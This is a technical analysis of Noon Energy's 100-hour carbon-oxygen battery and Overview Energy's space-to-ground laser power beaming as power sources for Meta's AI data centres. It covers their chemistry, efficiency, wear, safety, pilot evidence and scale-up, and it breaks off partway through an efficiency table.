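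Noon's battery can supply power in any weather, but it must be charged beforehand. It could also cover nights, though its efficiency would then matter more. Supplying 1 GW for 12 hours every night would take about 5,800 GWh more charging energy a year at 40% efficiency than at 85%, which is two-thirds of what the data centre uses. Over a single four-day lull, the difference would be about 100 GWh. Noon's battery would therefore be confined to lulls unless its efficiency is high enough to compete for nightly use as well.

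Neither deal would do much to fill the winter shortfall in solar power. Assuming a New York solar farm has an annual capacity factor of 20%, a 50-day spell below 10% would leave a solar-only data centre short by at least 600 GWh. Overview's beam could be used for more hours during the longer nights, but New York's winters are also cloudy. Adding wind would help more, because wind output is lowest in summer.

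| Gap | Overview's beam | Noon's battery | Main competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Covers it under clear skies | Can cover it, with losses every night | Lithium-ion batteries |
| Cloudy lull | Little or no help | About four days at full power, if charged | Gas turbines |
| Clear but windless lull | Helps at night | About four days at full power, if charged | Solar with lithium-ion, gas turbines |
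| Winter | Helps on clear nights | Covers a small part | More wind power, the grid |

Overview's beam could charge Noon's battery on clear nights before a lull in supply. Nothing in the April announcements suggests that Meta plans to use the two at the same site.

### Gas turbines and computing cuts

Grids already burn fuel to get through wind lulls. From 13 to 17 July 2022, New York's wind farms produced less than 2.5 GWh a day, roughly 5% of their output at full power. Gas, oil and imports filled the gap that month, according to Utility Consultation Group's *NY Electric Market Case Review* (2022).

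An 800 MW gas plant running for four days would fill the gap in the example above, and it could keep running on the fifth day, when Noon's battery would be close to empty. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes getting 90% of a site's power from solar and 10% from gas, mainly so that the site doesn't need lithium-ion batteries for the rare worst spells. The drawbacks are emissions and delay. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines. Fortune (2026) reported that some developers are nonetheless pairing gas generators with batteries while they wait for a grid connection.

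A data centre can also use less power. Cutting its load by a quarter during the four-day lull would reduce the missing energy from 76.8 GWh to 52.8 GWh. The Nicholas Institute (2026) at Duke University modelled data centres that reduce demand at peak times, and found that their electricity would cost $2.50 to $8 less per megawatt-hour and the grid would need fewer new gas plants. But those cuts cover the most expensive peak hours. Slowing a quarter of a gigawatt of AI hardware for four days would cost far more in lost computing, so a company in a hurry would probably burn gas before slowing its hardware.

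## How Noon's battery stores electricity

Noon's battery uses electricity to make fuel when power is plentiful, then turns the fuel back into electricity when power is scarce. Its central part, a reversible solid oxide cell, is a hot ceramic device that does both. The fuel is made from carbon dioxide (CO2) and is almost certainly solid carbon, though Noon avoids saying so in its recent announcements.

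Noon has not published its design. The fullest public description of this kind of battery is *Rechargeable carbon-oxygen battery* (Graves and Mogensen, 2017), a patent owned by the Technical University of Denmark, where Graves, now Noon's chief executive, used to work. In Renewable Energy Magazine's *Noon Energy's renewable energy storage technology* (2021), Graves said that Noon's battery uses the core technology he helped develop there and at Columbia University, "with key modifications we invented". The patent is therefore a good guide to how the battery works in principle, but may not match the product in detail.

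### Charging and discharging

Each cell has two porous electrodes with a dense ceramic layer, the electrolyte, between them. The electrolyte lets oxygen ions through but blocks gases. It has to be hot for the ions to move quickly enough, and Graves and Mogensen give an operating range of 400–900 °C. Charging takes four steps:

1. CO2 flows from a tank to the negative electrode, where electricity pulls one oxygen atom off each molecule and leaves carbon monoxide (CO).
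2. The oxygen crosses the electrolyte as ions and forms oxygen gas on the far side, which the battery releases into the air.
3. The CO flows into a holder containing a catalyst such as iron or nickel. There, two molecules of CO react to form one atom of solid carbon and one molecule of CO2.
4. The carbon stays in the holder and the CO2 goes back to the cells.

To discharge, the battery runs the same steps backwards. CO2 reacts with the stored carbon to make CO, which flows to the cells. Oxygen from the air crosses the electrolyte and turns the CO into CO2, releasing electrons that flow through the external circuit as current. The CO2 returns to its tank for the next charge.

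The gas has to circulate many times because only some of its carbon settles out on each pass. In one of the patent's examples, the gas is 77% CO when it leaves the cells during charging and 33% CO after the holder, which means that about a quarter of its carbon settles out per pass.

### Chemistry and heat

The energies involved are per mole, a fixed number of atoms or molecules that weighs 12 g for carbon, 28 g for CO and 44 g for CO2:

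- splitting carbon dioxide: CO2 → CO + ½O2 takes in 283 kJ
- depositing carbon: 2CO → C + CO2 releases 172 kJ
- burning carbon, the overall discharge reaction: C + O2 → CO2 releases 394 kJ

Making one mole of carbon requires splitting two moles of CO2, so the net energy stored is 2 × 283 − 172 = 394 kJ, the same amount that discharge releases.

The battery's efficiency depends largely on the 172 kJ of heat released for each mole of carbon deposited. At 700–800 °C, heat can supply roughly 90 of the 283 kJ needed to split a mole of CO2, and electricity supplies the rest. Depositing carbon releases 86 kJ per mole of CO, nearly as much heat as the cells can use. On discharge, the cells give off heat, and the carbon needs heat to turn back into gas. If heat moves between the cells and the holder without much loss, the battery wastes little energy. On this basis, Graves and Mogensen put the maximum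 theoretical efficiency at 100% and expected 80–95%.

To exchange heat with the cells, the holder has to be slightly hotter than them during charging and slightly cooler during discharge. This is awkward because carbon forms more readily at lower temperatures. *Thermal Energy Storage Using the Boudouard Reaction* (2020), a conference presentation on storing solar heat with the same carbon reaction, suggests running the reaction in both directions at about 600–800 °C by adjusting the starting mix of carbon and CO2. Graves and Mogensen also propose a chain of four batteries at 750, 700, 650 and 600 °C, each passing its spare heat to the next.

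### Is the fuel really solid carbon?

Public documents up to early 2026 indicate that the carbon in Noon's battery is solid. The California Energy Commission's *Grant Request Form (GRF)* (2021), for Noon's first state grant, describes splitting CO2 into solid carbon and oxygen. In 2023 Canary Media described the carbon as powdery. Energize Innovation's *Pilot Demo of Ultra Low Cost, Long-Duration Energy Storage*, a project page with results for 2025, also describes it as solid. So does Latitude Media's *Noon Energy successfully demos its 100-hour carbon-oxygen battery*, which is based on an interview with Graves in January 2026.

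Other descriptions are vaguer. The California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Noon Energy Inc* (2024), for a second, larger grant, mostly refers to "non-metal oxide chemicals" and "storage chemicals". But its list of measurements that Noon must report includes the fill levels of a "CO2 storage tank" and a "solid C storage tank", which identifies the chemicals as carbon dioxide and solid carbon. Noon Energy mentioned only "carbon and oxygen" when it announced the Meta agreement. By August, Bonner was reporting the label "reversible electrofuels", which usually means liquid or gaseous fuels made with electricity, and in December wrote only of a "carbon-based medium".

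Noon may have changed the fuel, but it seems much more likely that the company is just keeping its design secret, since nothing public describes a different system. Still, Noon has not said what the 25 MW project for Meta will store, or whether its current cells make CO as a separate step, as in the patent.

### How much carbon is behind 100 GWh

Suppose the battery turns 60% of the fuel's chemical energy into electricity. (This is an assumption, as Noon has not published the figure.) To deliver 100 GWh, it would have to start with 100 ÷ 0.60 = 167 GWh of fuel:

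- as carbon, at 9.1 kWh per kilogram: about 18,300 tonnes
- as carbon monoxide, at 2.8 kWh per kilogram: about 59,400 tonnes

The first project, a fortieth of the size, would need about 460 tonnes of carbon. These amounts are modest for an industrial site. The CO2 is bulkier. Discharging turns 18,300 tonnes of carbon into about 67,000 tonnes of CO2, all of which the battery has to store for recharging.

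The battery's planned size also suggests that it stores energy as solid carbon rather than CO. Under the 2024 grant, Noon planned to fit 10 MWh into a 40-foot shipping container. By the same arithmetic, that would take 1.8 tonnes of carbon, which would fit easily. Storing the energy as CO would take 5.9 tonnes of gas, which would fill about 52 cubic metres even at 100 times atmospheric pressure. A standard 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so this would leave little room for the cells, the insulation and the CO2 tank.

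### Why extra hours cost less than extra power

Adding hours of storage to a lithium-ion battery requires more cells, Graves points out in Energy-Storage.news' *Reversible solid oxide fuel cells*. In Noon's design, the number of ceramic cells determines the power, and the size of the tanks determines how much energy the battery can store. Extending the 25 MW project from 100 hours to 200 would require tank space for another 460 tonnes of carbon and 1,700 tonnes of CO2, but no more cells. Doubling its power to 50 MW would require twice as many cells. Graves told Canary Media that the tanks' contents are so cheap that the tanks themselves cost Noon more.

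The argument is sound if the carbon tank is a simple container. In the patent, however, the tank is also a hot chemical reactor, with a catalyst inside and close thermal contact with the cells. A reactor large enough for 18,300 tonnes of carbon would cost far more than a silo and constantly lose heat. Noon could instead form the carbon in a small reactor and move the powder to a cold tank, but it would need machinery to carry the hot powder and keep the catalyst from leaving with it. The cost of extra hours of storage depends heavily on which approach Noon uses, and that is not public.

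The cells also limit how fast the battery can recharge. At a round-trip efficiency of 50%, fully charging the reserved 100 GWh of storage at 1 GW would take more than eight days. Solid oxide cells can often take in power faster than they deliver it, so Noon may be able to shorten the charging time, but it has not published a charging rate.

### Where the energy goes

The cells themselves lose some energy. An ideal carbon-oxygen cell would charge and discharge at about 1 volt. A real one needs a higher voltage to charge and delivers a lower one when it discharges, and engineers call the difference from the ideal voltage overvoltage. If a cell charged at 1.15 volts and discharged at 0.85, for example, it would lose 26% of the energy before any other losses. Running cells more slowly reduces the overvoltage but requires more of them for the same output. Noon's second grant sets a maximum output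 of 100 kW and a nominal output of 35 kW, so the system's measured efficiency could depend a good deal on which output the testers use.

Blowers and compressors also use power. Compressing CO2 for storage typically takes around 100 kWh per tonne, so 67,000 tonnes would take 6.7 GWh, or nearly 7% of a 100 GWh discharge. Storing the CO2 at low pressure would avoid most of this energy use but require enormous tanks.

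Standby losses could be large for a battery that sits idle most of the year. If keeping the 25 MW system hot took 1% of its rated power (again an assumption), it would use 2 GWh over 8,000 idle hours, not much less than one full discharge. Letting the cells cool would save that energy but delay the restart. German researchers warmed a test stack at 2 °C per minute. At that rate, reaching 770 °C takes more than six hours. With weather forecasts, operators would usually have more warning than that of a lull, but not of a sudden power cut.

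The German test gives a rough idea of the total loss in the cells. In *Reversible Long-Term Operation of a MK35x Electrolyte-Supported Solid Oxide Cell-Based Stack*, Riegraf, Szabo and colleagues (2024) report that their ten-cell stack made hydrogen from steam at 96.8% electrical efficiency and turned hydrogen back into electricity at 48.8%. That gives a round-trip efficiency of 47%, before counting the pumps or the heat needed to make steam. Discharge efficiency was low partly because a quarter of the hydrogen left the stack unused. Recycling all of it could raise discharge efficiency to about 65% and round-trip efficiency to 63%.

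Tokyo Tech has tested a battery with chemistry much closer to Noon's. Called a carbon/air secondary battery, it makes carbon from CO2 in a solid oxide cell and then oxidises the carbon with air. *Carbon/air secondary battery (CASB)* (2021) reports a charge-discharge efficiency of 38% for an early laboratory cell, so an engineered system might do considerably better.

Noon has become more cautious about its battery's efficiency. In 2021 it told California that the battery matched lithium-ion, which typically returns about 85% of the energy put in, and in 2023 it still claimed "near lithium-ion levels". Under its 2024 grant, Noon is to demonstrate at least 50%, with a "pathway" to more. Noon may expect to beat that minimum, but it is the only efficiency the company is known to have agreed to demonstrate to a funder. At 50%, covering the 76.8 GWh gap in the earlier four-day example would take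 154 GWh of charging.

### How quickly the cells wear out

Heat slowly changes the fine structure of the electrodes, and making fuel at high current can damage them badly. Graves worked on this problem before he founded Noon. His paper *Reversing and Repairing Microstructure Degradation in Solid Oxide Cells During Operation* describes four ways to undo the damage, including alternating between making fuel and using it.

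In the 2015 experiment behind this method, cells that split steam continuously at 1 ampere per square centimetre suffered severe damage near the oxygen electrode, and their electrical resistance rose sharply. Cells that switched back and forth between the two modes showed no such damage after 4,000 hours, and their resistance fell slightly. This is encouraging for a battery, which has to switch anyway. But 4,000 hours is less than six months, and a multi-day battery would switch much less often than one that cycles daily. It might make fuel for a week or more at a time, which is closer to the continuous operation that caused the damage.

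The stack that Riegraf and colleagues tested ran for 3,446 hours and 137 daily cycles. Every 1,000 hours, the voltage it needed to make hydrogen rose by 0.58% and the voltage it produced as a fuel cell fell by 1.23%. The researchers rank these rates among the lowest in the literature. If the output voltage kept falling at the same rate, it would be down 10% after about 8,100 hours of operation.

How long that takes depends on use. If the battery discharged fully ten times a year, for 100 hours each time, and took 200 hours to recharge after each discharge, it would run for 3,000 hours a year and lose 10% in a little under three years. In its second grant application, Noon anticipates a life of up to 20 years. At that rate of wear, Noon would have to replace the cells several times in that period or install spare ones at the start. Hours on hot standby might add to the wear. However, an earlier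 stack of the same German type ran purely as a fuel cell for more than 20,000 hours and lost only 0.7% per 1,000 hours.

Both long reversible tests used steam and hydrogen, so they could not reveal a problem specific to carbon. If carbon forms inside an electrode instead of in the holder, it can block the pores or break the electrode apart. Nickel, a common electrode material, promotes this carbon formation. Graves and Mogensen avoid the problem in theory by choosing electrode materials that don't promote the carbon reaction. Tokyo Tech's cell did run on carbon and its performance held steady, but only for ten cycles.

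Graves also points out that the fuel cell industry has a couple of gigawatts of solid oxide cells in use. Those plants run on natural gas and only generate power, so they are good evidence that factories can make durable cells in large numbers, but weaker evidence about cells that must both charge and discharge. The largest validated reversible system Riegraf and colleagues knew of in 2024 was rated at 150 kW. Noon's field tests have since added thousands of hours of operation.

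### The connection to Mars

Press coverage often links Noon's battery to MOXIE, a NASA experiment that made oxygen on Mars aboard the Perseverance rover. Clean Energy Ventures, one of Noon's investors, said in 2023 that "core components of the technology" were already operating on the rover.

MOXIE tested part of Noon's process, the first step of charging, in a harsh environment. The device used solid oxide cells to split CO2 into CO and oxygen at around 800 °C, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*. Graves was on the MOXIE team, and OxEon Energy, which developed MOXIE's cells, is a partner in Noon's first California grant.

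MOXIE did not test the rest of Noon's process, since it made no solid carbon, stored no fuel and never ran in reverse to generate electricity. Its output of 6–10 g of oxygen an hour corresponds to storing energy at 50 watts at most, while Noon's first project for Meta is to deliver 25 million watts. NASA required MOXIE to work at least ten times, but a commercial battery would have to run for years.

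### Carbon monoxide, heat and cracking

Noon says its battery avoids the main danger of lithium-ion, in which one overheating cell makes neighbouring cells overheat too. Energize Innovation attributes this to keeping the reactive materials physically apart. According to the 2024 grant papers, a failure is expected to shut the system down until someone repairs it. This expectation is based on Noon's own tests and modelling.

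Carbon monoxide (CO) is the most serious of the battery's other hazards. It is flammable, has no smell and can kill at concentrations well below 1%, and the gas circulating in the patent's design is up to 77% CO. Some CO can also end up in the CO2 tank, because the gas leaving the cells on discharge may still be 10% CO. If the fuel is solid carbon, the only CO present at any moment is in the pipes and the reactor, plus any impurity in the tank. If Noon stored energy as CO instead, the full Meta reservation would put tens of thousands of tonnes of the gas near data centres, and permits would be far harder to get.

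Hot carbon also burns if air reaches it, and a large leak of CO2 can suffocate people nearby. The California Energy Commission requires the second pilot's design to include gas alarms, containment and fire suppression, and Noon has to report any safety incidents. Chemical plants handle all these materials routinely, so the hazards are manageable, but the hazards make the battery more like a small chemical plant than a row of lithium-ion containers.

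Temperature changes mainly threaten the equipment. The layers of a cell expand by different amounts as they warm, and ceramic is brittle, so a rapid change can crack it or break a seal and let fuel and air mix. Switching between charging and discharging changes the temperature even if the battery never cools down. The German stack survived its 137 switches and two shutdowns for maintenance, but it had only ten cells. A 25 MW system would need many thousands, and Noon would have to keep one cracked cell from disabling the cells around it.

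## What Noon's pilots have shown and how far they are from 25 MW

Noon has kept a complete battery running for months, apparently a first for a carbon-oxygen system. But it has not published a measured efficiency or rate of wear for either of its two pilots, and city records raise doubts about what the second one stores.

### The January 2026 demonstration

Noon Energy wrote when it announced its first pilot that a containerised system had run for thousands of hours "with storage of over 200 hours of energy capacity". Energize Innovation, which tracks California's energy grants, reports that Noon built and tested the system during 2025, so the system had run for less than a year. Noon first operated a single module, then the full system, charging and discharging both in a pattern like a solar plant's.

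The 200-hour figure is harder to interpret. Energy-Storage.News' *US startup Noon Energy unveils ‘multi-day baseload’ energy storage tech demonstration* (2026) took it to mean discharge at maximum output, and Electrek's *Noon Energy proves 100+ hour battery for clean energy storage* reported that the battery exceeded 200 hours "in some tests". Noon's own wording describes a capacity, which a company can calculate without a 200-hour test by dividing the stored energy by the power output. A battery on a solar pattern normally charges by day and discharges by night, so most of the thousands of hours probably tested daily cycling. Noon may also have done a 200-hour run, but it has not published a record of one.

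Noon also left out the system's power, its energy in kilowatt-hours, the number of cycles and any loss of performance. Graves said the company had "demonstrated its lifetime" but didn't say how long that was. The power was almost certainly below 50 kW, because he called Noon's next system, rated at 50 kW, "even larger". Even so, running for months with all the supporting equipment is a big advance on Tokyo Tech's laboratory cell, which ran for ten cycles.

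### What is standing in East Palo Alto

Noon was still testing its second pilot when it announced the system on 2 December 2026, according to Bonner (2026), in *Noon Energy deploys first commercial-scale ESS in California pilot*. Noon will connect the 1 MW solar farm only after this testing, so the pilot has not yet demonstrated the planned 50 kW of firm power and 10 MWh of storage. Proctor (2026), in *Noon Energy Deploys Commercial-Scale, 100-Plus-Hour Energy Storage System*, wrote that Noon had "completed" a second successful demonstration, but that can only be true of an early stage of the work.

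A year earlier, Noon Energy (2025) proposed a much smaller system in the plan it submitted to the city for a temporary permit. The system would store 0.5 MWh and deliver 50 kW for ten hours. It would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, keep the hydrogen in cylinders and turn it back into water to generate power. The plan does not mention storing carbon. The City of East Palo Alto's *Noon Energy/ 350 Demeter Street Temporary Use Permit* (2026), a notice filed with the state in February, also describes hydrogen.

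The amount of hydrogen is consistent with the smaller figure, 0.5 MWh. The City of East Palo Alto's *East Palo Alto Director's Level Reading Regular Session Agenda* (2025) lists about 66 cylinders with a total capacity of 13,200 standard cubic feet. That much hydrogen, roughly 32 kg, contains just over 1 MWh of chemical energy. Converting about half of that energy into electricity would yield the planned 0.5 MWh. Even with no losses, the cylinders could supply only about a tenth of the 10 MWh that Noon announced.

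Noon may have changed its plans during 2026 and installed a carbon store. It may also be testing the cells on hydrogen first and planning to add the carbon equipment later, since solid oxide cells can run on either fuel. Or it may be moving away from carbon altogether, although its December description still referred to a carbon-based medium. The second explanation seems the most likely, but the city records make it less certain than Noon's older documents suggest that the Meta project will use solid carbon. If the pilot does run on hydrogen, it will test the cells and their controls but not the part of the battery that is supposed to make long storage cheap. Storing 2.5 GWh would take about 330,000 cylinders of the same kind.

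The permit lasts one year, and its conditions give two end dates, 23 November and 31 December 2026. Noon therefore needs an extension or a new permit to run the system through 2027, and the solar farm needs its own permits. Another condition limits operation to 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays. This limit may apply only to staff, but if it also covers the battery, Noon cannot discharge it there for more than ten hours at a time.

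### Reading 50 kW, 10 MWh and 1 MW

The planned 10 MWh would last 200 hours at 50 kW but 100 hours at 100 kW, so a claim of 200 hours means little unless Noon also states the power output.

At a capacity factor of 25%, the solar farm would generate 2,190 MWh a year, five times the 438 MWh that 50 kW of firm power uses. Battery losses account for only a small part of the gap. If 60% of the supply passed through the battery at 50% efficiency, providing the 50 kW would take about 700 MWh a year. That leaves nearly 1,500 MWh, which Noon could sell if the site has a suitable grid connection.

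Winter probably explains more. To supply 50 kW through a 14-hour night, the battery has to deliver 0.7 MWh, and at 50% efficiency it needs 1.4 MWh to recharge. Recharging over ten hours of daylight takes 140 kW, nearly three times the battery's output. A 1 MW farm could often provide this even on a dull day, but a 250 kW farm could not. Noon may also simply have picked a convenient size.

### From 50 kW to 25 MW, and then to 1 GW

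The first project for Meta is much larger than the pilot:

- power: 25 MW ÷ 50 kW = 500 times
- energy: 2.5 GWh ÷ 10 MWh = 250 times

If the pilot does hold 0.5 MWh, the 25 MW project would need to store 5,000 times as much energy. Filling the whole reservation would then take another 40-fold increase in both power and energy.

Noon can reach 25 MW by installing many modules instead of building one machine 500 times as large. In the papers for Noon's second grant, the California Energy Commission says the company's target for a commercial module is a 100 kW, 10 MWh unit in one 40-foot container. The Meta project will probably consist of about 250 of these containers, which would provide 25 MW and 2.5 GWh. Repeating a module is usually less risky than enlarging a chemical plant, because engineers can test one module before they build the rest.

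No such module is known to exist yet. Energize Innovation's *Scale-up of Ultra Low Cost Long-Duration Battery for Fully Reliable Renewable Power* describes the 50 kW system, built in 2025, as half-scale. Noon had ordered some parts for the full-scale version but planned to spend 2026 applying lessons from the smaller one to its design. If the full-scale containers could sustain only the grant's nominal output of 35 kW each, 250 of them would deliver 8.75 MW, and Noon would need about 714 to reach 25 MW.

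The table estimates how many cells each step would take, assuming that a cell delivers 40 watts. Noon has not published the real figure.

| Stage | Power | 100 kW containers | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 50 kW | Half of one | 1,250 |
| First Meta project | 25 MW | 250 | 625,000 |
| Full reservation | 1 GW | 10,000 | 25 million |

Making 625,000 cells in a year means making about 1,700 a day. Noon might be able to buy that many, since the fuel cell industry already has a couple of gigawatts of solid oxide cells in use. But the full reservation would equal about half the capacity now in use, and would almost certainly need a dedicated factory or a long-term contract with a large manufacturer.

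Small pilots also reveal little about rare faults. If one cell in 10,000 failed each year, the East Palo Alto system would probably run for eight years before it lost a cell, while the Meta project would lose more than 60 a year. Noon will have to show that it can isolate or replace failed cells without shutting down the rest.

By early December 2026, Noon had not announced a site, a permit or a factory for the 25 MW project. In April, Graves told Power Magazine that he looked forward to working with Meta on "building production capacity" and a supply chain "in the years ahead", which suggests that neither existed then. Noon has about 13 to 25 months left, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. Nearly a year passed between the city's hearing on the 50 kW pilot and the announcement that Noon had deployed it.

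Noon has to run the state-funded module for at least 12 months before the grant ends in June 2028, so the test must start by mid-2027 unless the state extends the term. To finish the Meta project in 2028, Noon would have to order most of the parts for it before having a year of results from even one full-size module.

### How Noon compares with iron-air

Form Energy and the Dutch start-up Ore Energy also sell 100-hour batteries. Both use iron-air cells, which work near room temperature and don't need Noon's hot ceramics. *100-hour LDES battery technologies from Form, Noon and Ore* (Critchley, March 2026) compared the three using published figures, and assumptions where those were missing.

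| | Form | Ore | Noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field record | First commercial batteries from autumn 2025 | Three months on the French grid, just under 1 MWh | Thousands of hours at an undisclosed power; 50 kW system under test |
| Round-trip efficiency | 35–40%, from various reports | 40–50%, assumed | 60–80%, from design documents; at least 50% required by its grant |
| Full discharge | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed |

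Form is well ahead in manufacturing. It opened its West Virginia factory in September 2024 and began deploying commercial batteries about a year later. According to Latitude Media's *The race for the 100 hour battery has new entrants*, Form has hundreds of employees, while Noon and Ore each have dozens. Form raised another $750 million in August 2026, according to Energy-Storage.News' *form energy*. If Noon had a factory today and matched Form's pace, its first commercial deliveries would come at the end of 2027.

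Ore is closer to Noon in size and has disclosed more about its test. It connected a 20-foot container to the grid at a site near Paris owned by the French utility EDF. It ran accelerated 24-hour charges and discharges there and simulated working alongside a wind farm. Neither company has released an efficiency measured in the field.

Noon could have a real advantage in efficiency. To deliver 2.5 GWh, a battery needs 6.6 GWh of charging at 38% efficiency (a figure Form itself has given), 5 GWh at 50% and 4.2 GWh at 60%. But Noon's 60% comes from a conference abstract by its own staff about what the design could support, and the 80% comes from a report on the US energy department's research database about what the battery could reach. If the pilots only just meet the grant's minimum, Noon will still beat Form's older figures, but by much less than the table implies. Noon's battery should also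 be more compact, with about five times as much energy per container as Ore's.

Energy-Storage.News doubted in April that Noon's battery could discharge completely, because running solid oxide cells down to zero counts as an uncontrolled failure. The concern is reasonable, since cells that run out of fuel while still producing current can be permanently damaged. However, Noon keeps its fuel in a separate tank and can stop the discharge while some is left. A slightly larger tank could then deliver the promised energy, at little extra cost if the tanks are as cheap as Graves says. Noon does not seem to have answered the doubts in public, although its 2024 grant papers listed an "ability to support deep discharge".

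The publication also questioned whether the 200-hour figure would hold up in real conditions, and in August it still called the figure unproven. This doubt is more serious than the other because only a long test can resolve it.

### What the Sabanci agreement adds

The August agreement with Sabanci Renewables would combine Noon's batteries with Sabanci's solar and wind farms, according to Bonner (2026), in *Noon Energy makes 1GW US AI infrastructure agreement*. Sabanci would supply the charging power, whereas the Meta announcement includes no partner to do that.

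The target of "up to 1 GW" looks very ambitious beside Sabanci's plan for a 3 GW US portfolio within five years. At a capacity factor of 25%, that portfolio would average 750 MW, too little to sustain 1 GW of firm power even with no losses. A portfolio with a lot of wind would average more, but Sabanci would still have to commit nearly all of it to Noon's projects. The companies did not announce a first site or a date.

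Sabanci Climate Ventures, the sister company that helped arrange the deal, has invested in Noon and benefits if Noon signs customers, so the agreement is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected buyer. However, an investor may have seen test data that the public has not.

### How to tell whether the 25 MW project works

Noon's state grant is a good model for a test, since it calls for at least a year of operation with data every 15 minutes. For the Meta project, the most useful measurements would be:

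- **Energy delivered:** 25 MW for 100 hours without a break, metered at the grid connection after the blowers and heaters have taken their share.
- **Round-trip efficiency:** all the electricity used over several months, including standby, set against all the electricity delivered.
- **Charging time:** how many hours a full recharge takes.
- **Wear:** the loss of output after about 3,000 hours of use that includes multi-day runs as well as daily cycles.
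- **Readiness:** how often the battery reaches full power on request after weeks of standing idle.

A year would allow about 29 full cycles if each took 100 hours to discharge and 200 to recharge. That is more cycles than a data centre would need for rare lulls, and probably enough to expose a serious design fault, but a year is too short to confirm a 20-year life.

Better evidence could come sooner from East Palo Alto. A continuous 200-hour discharge at 50 kW, published with the meter readings and the name of the fuel, would confirm the 10 MWh figure and answer most of the questions left open in the city records.

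It would be a bad sign if Noon had no site or cell supplier by mid-2027, or if it removed the pilot without publishing its efficiency. A permit application for the Meta project that listed large hydrogen tanks would suggest that the carbon store had not worked. So would a project that opened with 25 MW of cells but only 10 or 20 hours of storage. A one-year delay would be weaker evidence against the technology, because Fervo and Form both missed their first dates and later won much larger orders.

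## How Overview would send power from orbit to a solar farm

Overview's system would convert energy three times between the Sun and the grid. Solar panels on a satellite would turn sunlight into electricity, lasers would turn the electricity into near-infrared light (just beyond the red end of human vision), and the panels of a solar farm would turn the light back into electricity. A solar farm in daylight needs only one conversion, and the extra two would waste most of the energy. Overview accepts this loss because a satellite in geosynchronous orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and the farm's panels would otherwise produce nothing at night.

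People have proposed versions of this for a century. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested beaming sunlight down with mirrors in 1923, according to Space Frontier Foundation's *Sunrise in Orbit* (2024). In 1968, the engineer Peter Glaser proposed the modern version, satellites that would send power to Earth as microwaves, and in 1973 he received the first patent for one. In 1975, NASA engineers beamed about 30 kW across 1.5 km of desert at Goldstone, California. *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists that test among the field's milestones. Davis's patent, *Solar energy system with relay satellite* (1981), describes a design that would preferably use a laser. None of these designs led to a working power station in orbit. Interest has since revived, and Live Science's *'We're not a competitor to fusion. We are fusion'*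 reports that projects in China, Japan, Britain and the United States aim for test launches within five years.

### From sunlight to laser light

Overview Energy plans to use the same type of solar cells in orbit as solar farms use on the ground, with concentrators that direct extra sunlight onto them. The cells would power hundreds of modules of laser diodes, small semiconductor devices that emit light of nearly a single wavelength. Radiators would cool the diodes, and optics would combine their light and point it at the Earth. Each satellite would have a 200 m array and deliver about 1 MW, according to The Space Show's *Marc Berte & Paul Jaffe of the Overview Energy Co* (2026), a summary of an interview with Overview's co-founder and its head of systems engineering.

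Overview's patent, *Space-based solar power system* (2026), mainly covers the wiring between solar cells and laser diodes. Too much current destroys a laser diode, so engineers normally put control electronics between the diodes and their power supply. But the current a solar cell can produce is limited by the amount of sunlight it receives, so Overview connects the cells directly to the diodes, in proportions that let the cells limit the current. Omitting the electronics saves weight, cost and some energy.

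Laser diodes are also more efficient when cold. The patent gives efficiencies of 60–65% at room temperature, more than 70% at about 0 °C and 85% at −40 °C in some laboratory tests. In space, a radiator in the satellite's shade can cool the diodes without using power, whereas refrigerating them on the ground uses more power than it saves.

The satellite would need large radiators to cool its lasers. Lasers with 70% efficiency would produce about 560 kW of heat while delivering 1 MW of light to the ground. A radiator at 0 °C gives off roughly 570 watts per square metre if both faces point at dark space, so the satellite would need about 1,000 square metres of radiator, or a fifth of an American football field. That seems feasible on a satellite the size of two football fields, though the radiators would add weight.

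Independent sources give lower laser efficiencies. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) puts diode and fibre lasers at 30–40% once supporting equipment is included. Landis (2025), in *Laser Power Beaming for Applications on the Moon*, uses 38% in a NASA design for powering lunar landers. He chose a fibre laser because diode lasers, though efficient, spread their light too widely for a receiver about a metre across. Overview can tolerate a wider beam because its receiver is a whole solar farm, but 70% efficiency for a complete laser system in orbit is still a goal.

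### Why near-infrared light suits silicon

A solar cell produces at most one electron of current from each photon (particle of light) it absorbs. In silicon, freeing an electron takes about 1.12 electronvolts, the energy of a photon with a wavelength of 1,107 nanometres (nm), according to *Directed High-Energy Infrared Laser Beams for Photovoltaic Generation of Electric Power* (Soref, De Leonardis and colleagues, 2024). Photons with longer wavelengths have too little energy and mostly pass through the cell. Photons with shorter wavelengths have more energy than the cell can use, and the excess becomes heat.

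A green photon carries about 2.25 electronvolts. The solar cell delivers the resulting electron at around 0.6 volts, so only 27% of the photon's energy becomes electricity. Overview's patent application, *SPACE-BASED SOLAR POWER SYSTEM* (2025), lists possible wavelengths of 808, 915 and 976 nm. A photon at 976 nm carries 1.27 electronvolts, so an electron delivered at the same voltage carries 47% of its energy. If the cell captures 90% of the photons, its efficiency is about 42%, roughly twice its efficiency in sunlight.

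A wavelength even closer to 1,107 nm would reduce the output, because silicon becomes nearly transparent there. Soref and colleagues calculate that light at 1,075 nm penetrates about 0.94 mm into silicon before the material absorbs most of it, but an ordinary cell is only 0.18 mm thick.

Measurements support an efficiency of 40–50%. Soref and colleagues cite experiments in which silicon cells converted more than 45% of single-wavelength light, and nearly 40% at 1,064 nm. The light in those tests was almost 30 times as intense as Overview's planned peak, and cells are slightly less efficient in weaker light. Berte told MCJ in June that panels would convert 40–50% of the beam, although in February he had said up to 60%, according to The Space Show. The June figure is more credible, because a cell would have to produce at least 0.76 volts to reach 60% at 976 nm, more than the cells in ordinary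 silicon panels produce.

Heat should not be a problem at the intensity of Overview's beam. When Soref and colleagues simulated a 20 kW laser shining on a 0.6 square metre panel, the panel reached 277 °C and converted only 15% of the light. Overview's beam would be about 95 times less intense.

### What is left of 1,000 watts of sunlight

The table follows 1,000 watts of sunlight from the satellite's panels to the grid, in clear weather.

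| Stage | Efficiency | Basis | Watts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite's solar panels | 20% | Assumed, for ordinary cells | 200 |
| Laser diodes | 70% | The patent, for diodes at about 0 °C | 140 |
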